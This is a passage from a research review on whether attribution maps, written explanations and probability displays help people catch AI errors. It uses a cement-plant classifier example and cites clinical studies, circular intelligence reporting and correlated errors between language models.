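The benefit also depends on what the person does after rejecting an answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names objects in pictures and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell every right answer from every wrong one. If people replace the wrong answers with their own, someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

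As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They record whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The team did better than either alone in all five tasks whose explanations allowed verification. These tasks were the maze, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The team did not do better than both in 21 of the other 24 tasks, and 19 of those 21 used feature importance or attribution maps.

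The remaining three, starred in the table, involved judging the sentiment of a text, reasoning logically and classifying images. In each, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone. But it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The theory matches every result, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were out. They acknowledge that the theory may seem self-evident. If "allows verification" meant only "turned out to help", no experiment could contradict it. A firmer test would measure beforehand how quickly and accurately people can check an answer with each explanation, then predict which teams would improve. The table does show that the format of an explanation doesn't determine the result, since written rationales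 appear among both the successes and the failures. The usefulness of highlighted text also varies. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace if the source is trustworthy, but highlighted praise isn't enough to confirm that a whole review is favourable.

Complementary performance is also a stricter standard than catching more errors. The plant system is right 80 times in 100, and the analyst accepts 70% of its right conclusions and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. If a new panel raised her error detection rate to 70% and changed nothing else, she would catch 14 errors instead of 10. Her decisions would be correct 70 times in 100, compared with the system's 80. This panel would count as a failure in Fok and Weld's table, though an agency worried about missed errors might want it.

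Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. They conjecture that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because finishing it is easier than starting from nothing. If the question were which of three exits has the shortest path, they conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not. An attribution map can offer partial verification when it reveals a gross fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. The reviewer then has good reason to ignore the AI's answer, but not to believe the opposite.

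They deliberately leave auditing out of the theory but accept that explanations may be useful for it. However, auditing a model is connected to checking its individual conclusions. An analyst who knew from an audit that the plant classifier relied on the month could check every winter conclusion more closely, and might not need the attribution map for her own case.

### How much an explanation could add

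Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it could improve decisions. Their framework needs a list of possible states of the world s (the plant is operating or idle), a list of possible actions a (report a restart or don't), and a payoff u(a, s) for each combination. The value of any information V is then the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees it:

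R(V) = E [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

The reasoner knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state, works out the probabilities and picks the best action. The outer average is over all possible values of V.

An attribution map is worth nothing to this reasoner if she can already see the model's input and output. The software computes the map from them, so it contains no further information about the plant. In symbols, with X for the input, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation,

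R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who had the whole input would learn nothing from the attribution map or the model's prediction. Real analysts aren't ideal reasoners, so a map can still help them by making information in the image easier to find or use. But expecting this benefit means assuming that the analyst would otherwise have missed something in the input.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure how much she misses by treating the decisions she makes without the explanation as one more piece of information. Suppose each correct decision scores 1 and each incorrect one scores 0, so the average score is accuracy, and the ideal reasoner gets these invented results.

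| What the ideal reasoner knows | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only how common operating plants are | 0.60 |
| The analyst's unaided decisions | 0.75 |
| Her decisions and the attribution map | 0.77 |
| The whole image | 0.90 |

The image contains information worth 0.15 that her decisions don't reflect. The map supplies only 0.02 of that directly. It could add the other 0.13 only by prompting her to see something in the image itself. The last step is an experiment that compares her accuracy with and without the map. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the difference the map's behavioural value.

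The researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they do poorly without help. Highlighting words by importance raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so most of the gain from highlighting may have had little to do with which words the software chose. The original data didn't include the explanations people had seen, so the researchers recreated them for the theoretical estimates.

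In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Their own decisions already reflected nearly all the information the explanations could provide, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without any explanations.

The framework also helps separate auditing a model from checking a case. In a third test, the question was about the model itself: whether its training had included toxic comments. Explanations listing three features of the model's internal activity gave the ideal reasoner almost all the available information, so explanations can be highly informative when the question is about the model. But the simulated reviewer, another language model standing in for people, gained only 2 percentage points from three features and 4 from five.

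Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject Fok and Weld's requirement as too narrow. They argue that an explanation may help without revealing the answer, because it can be correlated with other information the person has. Even a notice that the system is often wrong could help if it prompted the person to use their own knowledge. This seems right, and it suggests a more modest use for maps. Suppose the agency stores its maps, later learns the truth, and finds that the system was wrong in 12 of 30 cases where the month had the longest bar but in only 8 of 170 others. A long month bar would then be a good reason to look harder at a new case, though the analyst couldn't verify the conclusion from it. She would need the agency's records to know this, because the bar doesn't show how often the system has been wrong.

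In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to design an explanation. They asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI used two features that the participants saw only under meaningless labels, so it had information they lacked. The prediction alone reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores brought no improvement, with a reduction of 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the features that supplied information missing from people's own estimates, the reduction was 6.94 points.

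The gain is small, and the researchers designed the task to include the gap in people's knowledge. To choose the highlights, they also needed other people's unaided estimates and the true prices. A comparable panel for the cement plant would require records of past cases in which analysts had settled on a judgment before seeing the AI's and someone later found out whether the plant was running.

### Relying on the track record instead

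An agency with a file like that might ask whether it needs explanations at all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defended computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation because it is a reliable process, even if they can't follow how it works. They named four sources of support: testing the software and its results, checking that the results are robust, the history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms in general. On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and the indicators of reliability lie outside the algorithm.

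Beisbart notes that AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and that comparisons with data show a high share of these predictions to be very accurate. This track record gives a biologist better grounds for relying on the next prediction than the panel's heat map would.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability as usually giving adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use the system. A system's reliability therefore depends on how those cases are grouped. If the classifier has been right about 90% of all plants but 60% of snow-covered ones, an analyst with a snowy image should use the lower figure. Fok and Weld make the same point with a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. They add that someone who relies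 on overall past performance always defers to the same party, so they can never do better than that party.

A model's good track record may also depend on a spurious cue. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability cannot by itself justify relying on deep learning models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious cues as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the networks that had learned the shortcut scored 0.92 on images like those they had trained on, while the others scored 0.89 and 0.90. An agency choosing by track record would therefore have chosen a faulty model. When the watermark stopped being a clue, the first group's score fell to 0.79.

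Counting errors also doesn't show how serious they are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability, however rare they are. Smart, James and colleagues argue that when using a model needs a moral justification, its reliability isn't enough, and people must build sound human procedures around its outputs. Both points apply to an analyst whose report may influence military action.

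Even a carefully kept record has few precedents for an unusual case. Suppose the agency has only three earlier cases of plants with this type of kiln in deep snow, and the system was right about all three. A system that is right 37% of the time in such cases would get all three right about once in 20 attempts, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. The agency would need 59 successes in a row to cast as much doubt on an accuracy of 95% or lower. The analyst might use the attribution map to judge whether the wider record applies to her case. If the classifier usually relies on the chimney and the trucks but this time relied on the snow around the kiln, its past successes are a weaker reason to believe it now.

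## Whether people shown attribution maps catch more wrong conclusions

An attribution map works as a check only if the reviewer notices when it looks wrong and rejects the conclusion because of it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) collects 68 experiments on how attribution maps for images affect people's performance. In the 47 experiments that compared results with and without maps, maps helped in 26, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because maps could help under some conditions of an experiment and make no difference under others.

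This kind of count gives a small pilot the same weight as a large trial, and only about half of the 68 experiments included a statistical analysis of people's performance. The count shows that null results and harm are common, but an agency couldn't use it to estimate how much a map would help its analysts.

The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence on the results, according to Müller. The task mattered more, and maps helped less often when it was about the image than when it was about the AI. In 54% of the experiments, the task was about the AI, such as predicting its next answer or deciding whether it relied on an artefact in the data. In 40% it was about the image, such as naming the bird in it, and the other 6% included both. An analyst who has to say whether a cement plant is operating has a task about the image.

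Müller also found that maps usually helped only with the AI's wrong predictions when the task was about the AI, and only with its right ones when the task was about the image. If the second result holds for analysts, a map would make them more willing to accept correct conclusions without helping them catch wrong ones. The abstract of the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), says only that AI accuracy "strongly modulated the outcomes".

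Few of these participants resembled professional analysts. At least 62% of the experiments used laypeople, mostly recruited online, and only six tested experts in the subject of the images. About 69% used collections of general images that anyone can classify.

### Predicting what the model will do

The best-known successes for attribution maps come from tasks that test how well people understand the AI. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin and colleagues showed 1,150 people a classifier's answers with attribution maps, then asked them to predict its answers to new images. The maps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, and of another that sorted leaves by features most people wouldn't know to look for. They didn't help people predict the mistakes of a classifier trained on everyday photographs.

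The husky result is good evidence that maps can help with an audit, but it is weaker evidence about verification.

Colin and colleagues found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how much it helped people, but they compared whole attribution methods, whose maps also differ in sharpness and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the map's accuracy. Its 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a series of curves, each a random walk of 200 points with a short peak or valley added somewhere. A simulated AI labelled each curve A for a peak or B for a valley, and a heat map coloured the stretch that supposedly determined the label.

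The curves had many other peaks and valleys, so participants needed the heat map to find the one that mattered. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more without it. For one group, the heat map was centred on the right stretch. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions correct | Participants who named the right pattern |
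|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gets 50% right, so the two least accurate maps were almost useless. Nobody who saw them got more than 75% right. The drop from 100% to 85% overlap may be due to chance. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold below which a map stops helping, but they can't say exactly where it is.

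Even with perfect maps, many people performed close to chance. When asked what the AI used, 31 of the 51 participants shown these maps named a wrong pattern, such as the general trend of the curve. Across the experiment, some people predicted the labels well but still described the wrong rule. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only in the group with perfect maps, so an agency can't tell whether its maps work by asking analysts if they understand them.

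The experiment supports the idea that faithfulness matters, at least for understanding a model. It couldn't test error detection, because the simulated AI was never wrong. Baer and colleagues also chose curves so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. An imagery analyst who sees colour beside a chimney may guess that the chimney mattered to the model, so a slightly misplaced map might do less harm in her work than it did in the experiment.

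### Judging the case itself

Two experiments from 2021 did much to lower expectations that explanations help people make decisions. In one, *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen and colleagues had 320 laypeople and 11 experts judge an AI's labels for photographs. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing people similar images from the training data. When telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the AI would have done alone. Müller cites this study among those in which maps led people to agree uncritically with wrong predictions.

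In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had participants judge whether written reviews were positive or negative, or answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

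Experiments with clinicians come closer to professional analysis, but many report only overall accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such work, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase equals one more correct reading in 125 and wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the maps last, so reading the scans a third time may have contributed. Since the figures combine the AI's right and wrong predictions, the rate at which surgeons caught its errors could have risen or fallen when the map was added.

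Other studies can't measure error detection. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with annotations on the image. But all the advice was correct, so they could have scored perfectly by accepting it without reading it.

A larger study of brain scans included wrong advice, and its results were more favourable to visual explanations. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 clinicians look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. Each clinician read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic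 Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were expert radiologists and that the advice was right for 80% of the cases.

Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved performance, especially on difficult cases with a bleed. This makes sense because an annotation shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then check for blood herself.

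The published odds ratio for accuracy is 1.84. For example, a clinician who is right 70% of the time has odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 4.29 to 1, or about 81%. But Yesil's figures compare correct annotated advice with no AI, so they don't isolate the effect of the annotations. They also leave out the wrong advice, so they don't show how often clinicians catch errors.

The conclusion that under-reliance does more harm also depends on the mix of cases, which here included four correct pieces of advice for every wrong one. An agency that considers missing an error much worse than rejecting correct advice could conclude from the same decisions that over-reliance does more harm.

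### Maps that showed an irrelevant cue

A randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023 gave maps a better chance to reveal errors. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

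Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations with every prediction. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the changes from that level, in percentage points, were as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
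|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost to the biased model. The 2.3-point gain wasn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may have helped somewhat, but the clinicians almost certainly remained less accurate than they would have been with no AI.

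These explanations did show the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had reason to distrust this highlighting, yet most of the accuracy loss remained. This is the best evidence here that people may fail to notice or use a warning sign on the map. However, the study measured accuracy across the three diagnoses, which is not quite the same as the share of wrong predictions that clinicians rejected.

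A separate experiment in 2022 gives some idea of how low that share can be. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

When the advice was wrong, the group with boxes reached the right diagnosis 23.6% of the time and the other group 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the advice was right, the group with boxes did clearly better, at 92.8% compared with 85.3%. Physicians with boxes also followed the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate a good AI system, so the explanations were probably tidier than real attribution maps. The experiment had no group that saw the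 advice alone, so we can't tell whether either display was better than none.

### Heat maps compared with written explanations

AI systems increasingly explain their conclusions in sentences, which a panel may show instead of an attribution map or next to one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. All had trained in reading chest X-rays, but the study was aimed at people who weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

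Every participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed only the AI's suggestion, one added a Grad-CAM heat map, one added a written explanation, and one added both. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and told participants that each used a different AI, but the same network made all the suggestions. The researchers selected cases so that the network was right 70% of the time, so each participant saw about 24 wrong suggestions.

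Three radiologists rated the clinical correctness of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness, because a sentence that accurately describes fluid in the lung is clinically correct even if the network never used the fluid. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half, which gave four kinds of case.

| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
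|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. In a confusing case, it correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled material into the lungs, but its poor explanations made participants doubt it. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. In a convincing case, it correctly identified pneumonia and gave good explanations.

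When the AI's suggestion is wrong, accuracy measures how often people catch the error. Kayser and colleagues report that this rate was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. In misleading cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the AI's mistake when they saw text than when they saw no explanation.

Text made people more likely to accept suggestions. They accepted 67.3% with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped in confusing cases, where participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heat map. Across all the cases, these gains and losses cancelled out. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, so an evaluation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the over-reliance.

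Text and heat map together produced the highest accuracy in revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion. In the paper's statistical model, accuracy in these cases was 76.5% with text alone and about 7 points higher with both. The combination also beat the heat map alone by 4.5 points and no explanation by 6.3, though another passage in the paper seems to put the gain over no explanation at 4.3. In misleading and confusing cases, however, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, and the combination lowered it by 3.9, a result just short of statistical significance.

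Poor explanations cause the same false alarms as odd-looking maps, since an analyst can't tell whether the conclusion is wrong or only badly explained. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong suggestions generally came with poorer explanations, but they had selected cases to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the link may be stronger or weaker in practice.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to how useful each explanation was. They liked text best and heat maps least, and they thought the same AI was 17% less accurate when it came with heat maps than when it came with text. Reading a case took an average of 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, and 43.1 with a heat map and text.

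### The same trade-off in people without training

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a larger effect of written explanations among laypeople. They asked 623 people with no medical background to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was wrong about two of them. The AI always displayed its prediction and confidence. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

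When a task has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The change in people's accuracy when the AI was wrong is therefore also the change in how often they caught its errors. Changes here are in percentage points, compared with people's unaided judgments.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
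| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display raised overall accuracy, the more it lowered error detection. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right 60% of the time, every display would have made them less accurate.

Adding the heat map to the prediction and confidence changed error detection by less than one point, which could easily be chance because each person saw only two wrong predictions. The extra drop in error detection with written explanations was statistically significant. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The description was plausible, but a layperson wouldn't know that a harmless mole can look like this.

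Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for a skin condition. AI assistance raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points, and wrong AI predictions hardly lowered that accuracy. Zewe's MIT news account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, presents this as a finding that clinicians "caught AI errors".

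The result doesn't quite show that, because the physicians' unaided first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, which left their accuracy little room to fall. A physician who swapped her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would also count as unchanged. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students' accuracy depended somewhat more than the physicians' on whether the AI was right, which suggests that expertise protects people to some extent. Analysts, who know their subject as the physicians do, might therefore resist a bad explanation better than the laypeople did.

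The physicians gained most from the prediction and confidence alone and least from written explanations, but the 8.1-point gap wasn't statistically significant. The format of a written explanation can also matter. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists made the best diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning from a language model, and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a list of alternative diagnoses.

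### Heat maps, text and probabilities

A simpler display would show the probability the AI assigns to each possible answer. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the one for the AI's chosen answer tends to be lower when that answer is wrong, so the display contains some of the information a reviewer needs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared this display with explanations in three experiments.

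The first two used visual puzzles in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either written or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

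In the second experiment, 100 people each solved ten puzzles. Twenty worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers for which the participant gave the correct answer. This is stricter than the error detection rate, because someone can rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.

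Each group had 20 people, who each faced four AI errors. Participants with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of these errors (13 of 80), the lowest rate of any group, and those with probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80), the highest, so the heat map group's rate was between the two. The difference across the four AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and their overall accuracy, between 53.5% and 60.5%, didn't differ significantly either.

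Another reason for caution is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, supplied the answers with written explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those with heat maps or probabilities. The two may make different kinds of mistakes, and some may be easier to spot than others. The result suggests that probabilities are worth testing against heat maps, but it doesn't establish that they are better.

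The third experiment reversed the order. Eighty people, none of whom saw a heat map, answered LSAT logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
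| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this group, the AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and no other group exceeded the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The accuracy advantage was large and statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues also report a significant difference in error recovery, but they print the same test statistic for both measures, so one of the printed values may be a copying mistake.

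One likely reason for the reversal is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the text and find the one that doesn't follow, which fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they allow verification. Laypeople looking at a mole can't check a written explanation this way because they don't know what a harmless mole may look like. An analyst reading a summary of three reports on the cement plant can check whether it matches the reports, but not whether the reports are true.

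Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in the puzzle experiment if the AI's answer had stood whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the participant's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, because people could no longer have overruled right answers. But error recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, leaving five more of the 80 errors uncorrected.

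## When agreement with an outside source is evidence

Unlike an attribution map, a cross-source comparison provides evidence about whether the conclusion is true. If a count of freight wagons shows that no cement has left the plant since last year, that is evidence against the classifier's conclusion that the plant is "operating", whether the classifier relied on the chimney, the trucks or the month.

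How much an outside source tells the analyst depends on two rates. Let a be the share of the system's right conclusions that the outside source agrees with, and b the share of its wrong conclusions that the source agrees with. Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of being right after agreement = prior odds × a / b

odds of being right after disagreement = prior odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

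The plant system is right 80 times in 100, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Suppose the outside source agrees with 90% of the right conclusions and 10% of the wrong ones. Agreement raises the odds to 4 × 0.9/0.1, or 36 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.97. Disagreement lowers them to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.44 to 1, a probability of about 0.31. The table compares this source with one that agrees with half of the wrong conclusions. (All these rates are invented.)

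| | Source agrees with 10% of wrong conclusions | Source agrees with 50% of wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions it agrees with, of 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong conclusions it agrees with, of 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of being right after agreement | 72/74 ≈ 0.97 | 72/82 ≈ 0.88 |
| Chance of being right after disagreement | 8/26 ≈ 0.31 | 8/18 ≈ 0.44 |

The left-hand column assumes that the source's errors are independent of the classifier's. Because there are only two possible labels, a source that agrees with a wrong conclusion must also be wrong. A source that mislabels 10% of plants will therefore agree with 90% of the classifier's right conclusions and 10% of its wrong ones. In the right-hand column, the source tends to mislabel the same plants as the classifier. Half of the classifier's errors then go unflagged, and agreement raises the probability that a conclusion is right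 only from 0.80 to 0.88.

Testing the outside source on its own wouldn't reveal whether it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose that, out of 100 plants, the classifier is wrong about 20 and the source is wrong about 10. If their errors are independent, about two of the source's errors will fall on plants that the classifier also gets wrong. But all ten could fall there, and the source would still be 90% accurate while confirming half of the classifier's mistakes.

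The agency can estimate b only from cases where it knows the classifier was wrong, and there may not be many. If the source agreed with 2 of 20 known errors, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 1% to 32%. At the upper end, agreement would raise the probability to only 0.92.

### How two sources come to share errors

Sources can share errors even when different people run different instruments. If a steam boiler is heating the offices of the idle plant, the boiler's plume appears in one satellite's image and its heat in another's thermal record, and both suggest a working kiln. The boiler doesn't affect the wagon count, so agreement from that count protects better against this mistake, though the wagons may be carrying off old stock.

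Documents often share errors because one was copied from another. Suppose two of the three reports on the plant repeat the same news agency story. An analyst who treats them as independent, each with the rates in the left-hand column, would calculate odds of 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. If the second report would have appeared in the same form whether or not the story was true, it adds no evidence, and the odds should stay at 36 to 1.

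Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for a single claim that arrives through several channels and so appears to be corroborated. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) documents a case involving an alleged deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. By March 2002 the CIA had issued three reports on the deal, all from one foreign intelligence service, and the CIA didn't know how that service had collected the information.

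In February 2003, to check whether a different service's information on Niger was independent, the CIA asked that service to confirm that the information hadn't come from another foreign government. The service, whose name is blacked out in the published report, replied that it was of "national origin". The question was sensible, but the answer rules out only that another government supplied the information. The service could still have obtained a forged document itself.

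On 3 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the US that documents describing the deal were forgeries. A day later, the US government learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents. An analyst who had treated the French assessment as a second source would have counted the forgeries twice.

The committee's *Niger Conclusions* adds that State Department analysts thought the CIA's own reporting was also based on the forgeries. Some of the evidence, including reports about an Iraqi delegation in Somalia in 1999, came from separate sources. It is also unclear how firmly France held its view, since the Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* reports that the French found little reason to believe the story. But these complications don't restore the lost corroboration.

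With AI systems, the shared origin may be the training data. *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* describes a real system similar to the plant classifier. The system estimates how much electricity a power station generates from visible and thermal signs in satellite images, after training on stations whose generation or emissions are known. An analyst who checked its output against a thermal record would be using a kind of evidence the model had already used. If she checked it against reported generation at the training stations, she would mainly learn how well the model fitted its training data. Even at new stations, the model may reproduce operators' reporting habits, such as leaving out short shutdowns.

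The developers of that approach belong to Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sources around the world. In *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found that 15 relied mainly on comparisons with other datasets to assess their accuracy. All 20 included some figures that emitters or governments had reported about themselves. Lancellotti and colleagues point out that any error in the International Energy Agency's data would also appear in two widely used databases, EDGAR and CEDS, so agreement between those two would not be evidence against such an error.

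Developers can also build in agreement after training. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) compares two versions of Climate TRACE's estimates of CO2 emissions from road traffic in US cities with Vulcan, a detailed US dataset. In the first version, total emissions were about 1.8 times Vulcan's. For the second, Climate TRACE multiplied all its traffic estimates by 0.3255 to make national emissions consistent with EDGAR. The city total was then about half of Vulcan's, although the two versions covered different sets of urban areas. A match with EDGAR's national total does not test the second version, because the developers chose the multiplier to produce that match.

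Vulcan is itself an estimate, made by Gurney's own group. It differed by only 0.13% on average from estimates based on traffic counters at 810 sites. But even that check may not be fully independent, because Vulcan uses traffic volumes to divide emissions among roads.

### A second model as the outside source

A panel may compare the system's conclusion with that of another AI model, but the two models may make the same mistake, even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. One leaderboard, Helm, had answers from 71 language models to 14,042 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they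 had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

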